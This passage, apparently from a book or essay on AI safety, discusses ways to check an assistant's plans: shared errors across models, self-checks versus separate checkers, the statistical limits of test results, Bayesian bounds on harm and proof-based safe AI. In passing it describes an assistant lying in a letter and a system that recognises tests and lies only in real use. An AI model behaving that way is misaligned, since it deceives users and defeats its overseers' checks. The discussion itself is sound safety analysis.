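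People seem to disagree in more useful ways than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

### How to make the checker more independent

The easiest measure is to have the model check its plan in a new conversation. This removes the bias that comes from having just written the plan, but not the model's misconceptions. If the model has wrongly learned that shops never take refunds out of couriers' wages, that error will be present in every conversation.

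Checking a plan with a different model helps more than checking it with a copy of the same model, though how much more depends on the task. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that copies of one model failed together far more often than independent models would. Mixing models removed the part of this association caused by using copies, but most of it came from cases that were hard for every model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

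Designers should therefore be careful about what they infer when several checkers agree. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes giving less weight to agreement between models that tend to make the same mistakes. Estimating that tendency requires cases with known answers, which are scarce for the plans that matter most.

Using models trained on different data might reduce shared errors more than using models from different companies, because developers train on much of the same public text. The study of small models lists similar training text as one possible cause of shared errors, but flawed questions and wrong answer keys could produce the same pattern. Researchers could test the effect of training text by training two otherwise similar models on different collections. Designers of norm detectors could at least use different films and annotators for each detector, but detectors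 that read the same world model would still share its mistakes.

Independence also has a drawback, because the planner has information that an outsider lacks. A separate model that sees only the letter can't check whether the coffee machine arrived intact. The designers would have to give it the delivery record and the woman's original request, but not the assistant's summary of them, which might contain the lie. A self-check may therefore be better at catching deliberate lies, since the planner has the information that shows they are false. It makes sense to use both kinds of check, because a separate checker may be better at catching sincere mistakes.

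### What tests can establish

Suppose the designers give the assistant 3,000 test cases and it never sends a bad letter. If its true failure rate is p, and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)^3000

which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.001. The designers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, a test with n cases and no failures gives a limit of 3/n. A single failure in the 3,000 cases would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

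That limit may not be low enough. An assistant that sends 1,000 letters a day could still send one bad letter a day without contradicting the test results. To lower the limit to one in a million, the designers would need about three million cases without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the test detects every failure. If the people grading the letters miss 60% of the lies, finding none only shows that the true rate is below about 0.25%.

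The cases must also be independent. If the designers write 50 scenarios and make 60 slight variations of each, and the assistant handles all variations of a scenario alike, they have really run only 50 tests. The limit is then nearly 6%. Results can cluster strongly by task. In *NormAct*, planners without a hint failed every scene in two of the eleven tasks, so a tester who left out those two tasks would have missed these failures.

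Above all, the test cases must come from the same source as the real ones. A planner that searches hard for plans that pass will produce letters unlike any in the test. The bias that Khullar and colleagues found is a milder example of this mismatch, because a checker can score 99% on another model's repairs and do worse on its own. Designers should therefore test the checker on plans the actual planner has just written, in the format they intend to use.

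Finally, the system must behave the same way in real use as it does in tests. If it can recognise a test and lies only in real use, it will pass all 3,000 cases, and adding more won't expose it. The calculation can't reveal this because it is valid only if the test cases are a fair sample of the system's behaviour.

### Bounding the probability of harm

Some researchers want a system to calculate an upper bound on the risk of each action before taking it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove theorems that could support this in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). The system considers many hypotheses about how the world works and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. For each hypothesis, it calculates how likely an action is to cause harm. It rejects the action if the risk is too high under any hypothesis that is still plausible.

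Suppose the assistant has two hypotheses about the shop. The first, with a probability of 0.9, is that the shop pays for refunds itself, in which case the letter has a 1% chance of harming the courier. The second, with a probability of 0.1, is that the shop usually takes refunds out of couriers' wages, in which case the chance is 60%. The average risk is 6.9%, so a system that accepts risks below 10% would send the letter, but a system with the same limit that uses the worst plausible hypothesis would not, because it would put the risk at 60%.

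The system needs a rule for when to discard a hypothesis. If one of the hypotheses is true, the chance that its probability ever falls below a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. So if the system keeps every hypothesis that retains at least a twentieth of its starting probability, it has at least a 95% chance of keeping the true one, however long it runs. As long as the true hypothesis is kept, the real risk is no higher than the highest risk that any remaining hypothesis predicts.

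This works only if the true hypothesis is on the list from the start, and nobody can write such a list for a world that includes shops, couriers and people's feelings. The calculations would also be far too large to do exactly, and the guarantee doesn't hold for a neural network's approximation. The hypotheses must also specify what counts as harm. If harm means breaking a norm, they must include an answer for cases such as the copied voice, where people haven't decided what the norm is. A list long enough to include the truth would probably also include a plausible hypothesis that almost any letter does harm, so the assistant would send nothing.

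*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. It could estimate the risk of another system's actions and block the dangerous ones. Separating the checker from the planner in this way would remove a system's motive to approve its own plans, but the two could still make the same mistakes, particularly if they learned from the same text.

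### Proving that a plan is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, which others can check. The planner can be opaque because the guarantee doesn't depend on trusting it.

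The program that checked the block puzzles does this on a small scale. Its world model is the list of what each action does, and its specification is the list of conditions and the goal. It can verify any plan completely because the puzzles' designers invented the world and wrote down all its rules.

For the refund letter, the world model would have to predict how the shop's staff will interpret each sentence, and the specification would have to define what counts as a misleading hint. Neither exists in mathematical form. If designers used a learned world model and a learned honesty detector instead, a proof would show only that the letter is acceptable according to those two components.

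Narrower guarantees are possible. A short program can stop the assistant from spending more than $200 without permission, whatever its planner proposes, as long as every payment goes through that program. The amount of a payment is exactly defined, and the program can check that amount without understanding what the payment is for.
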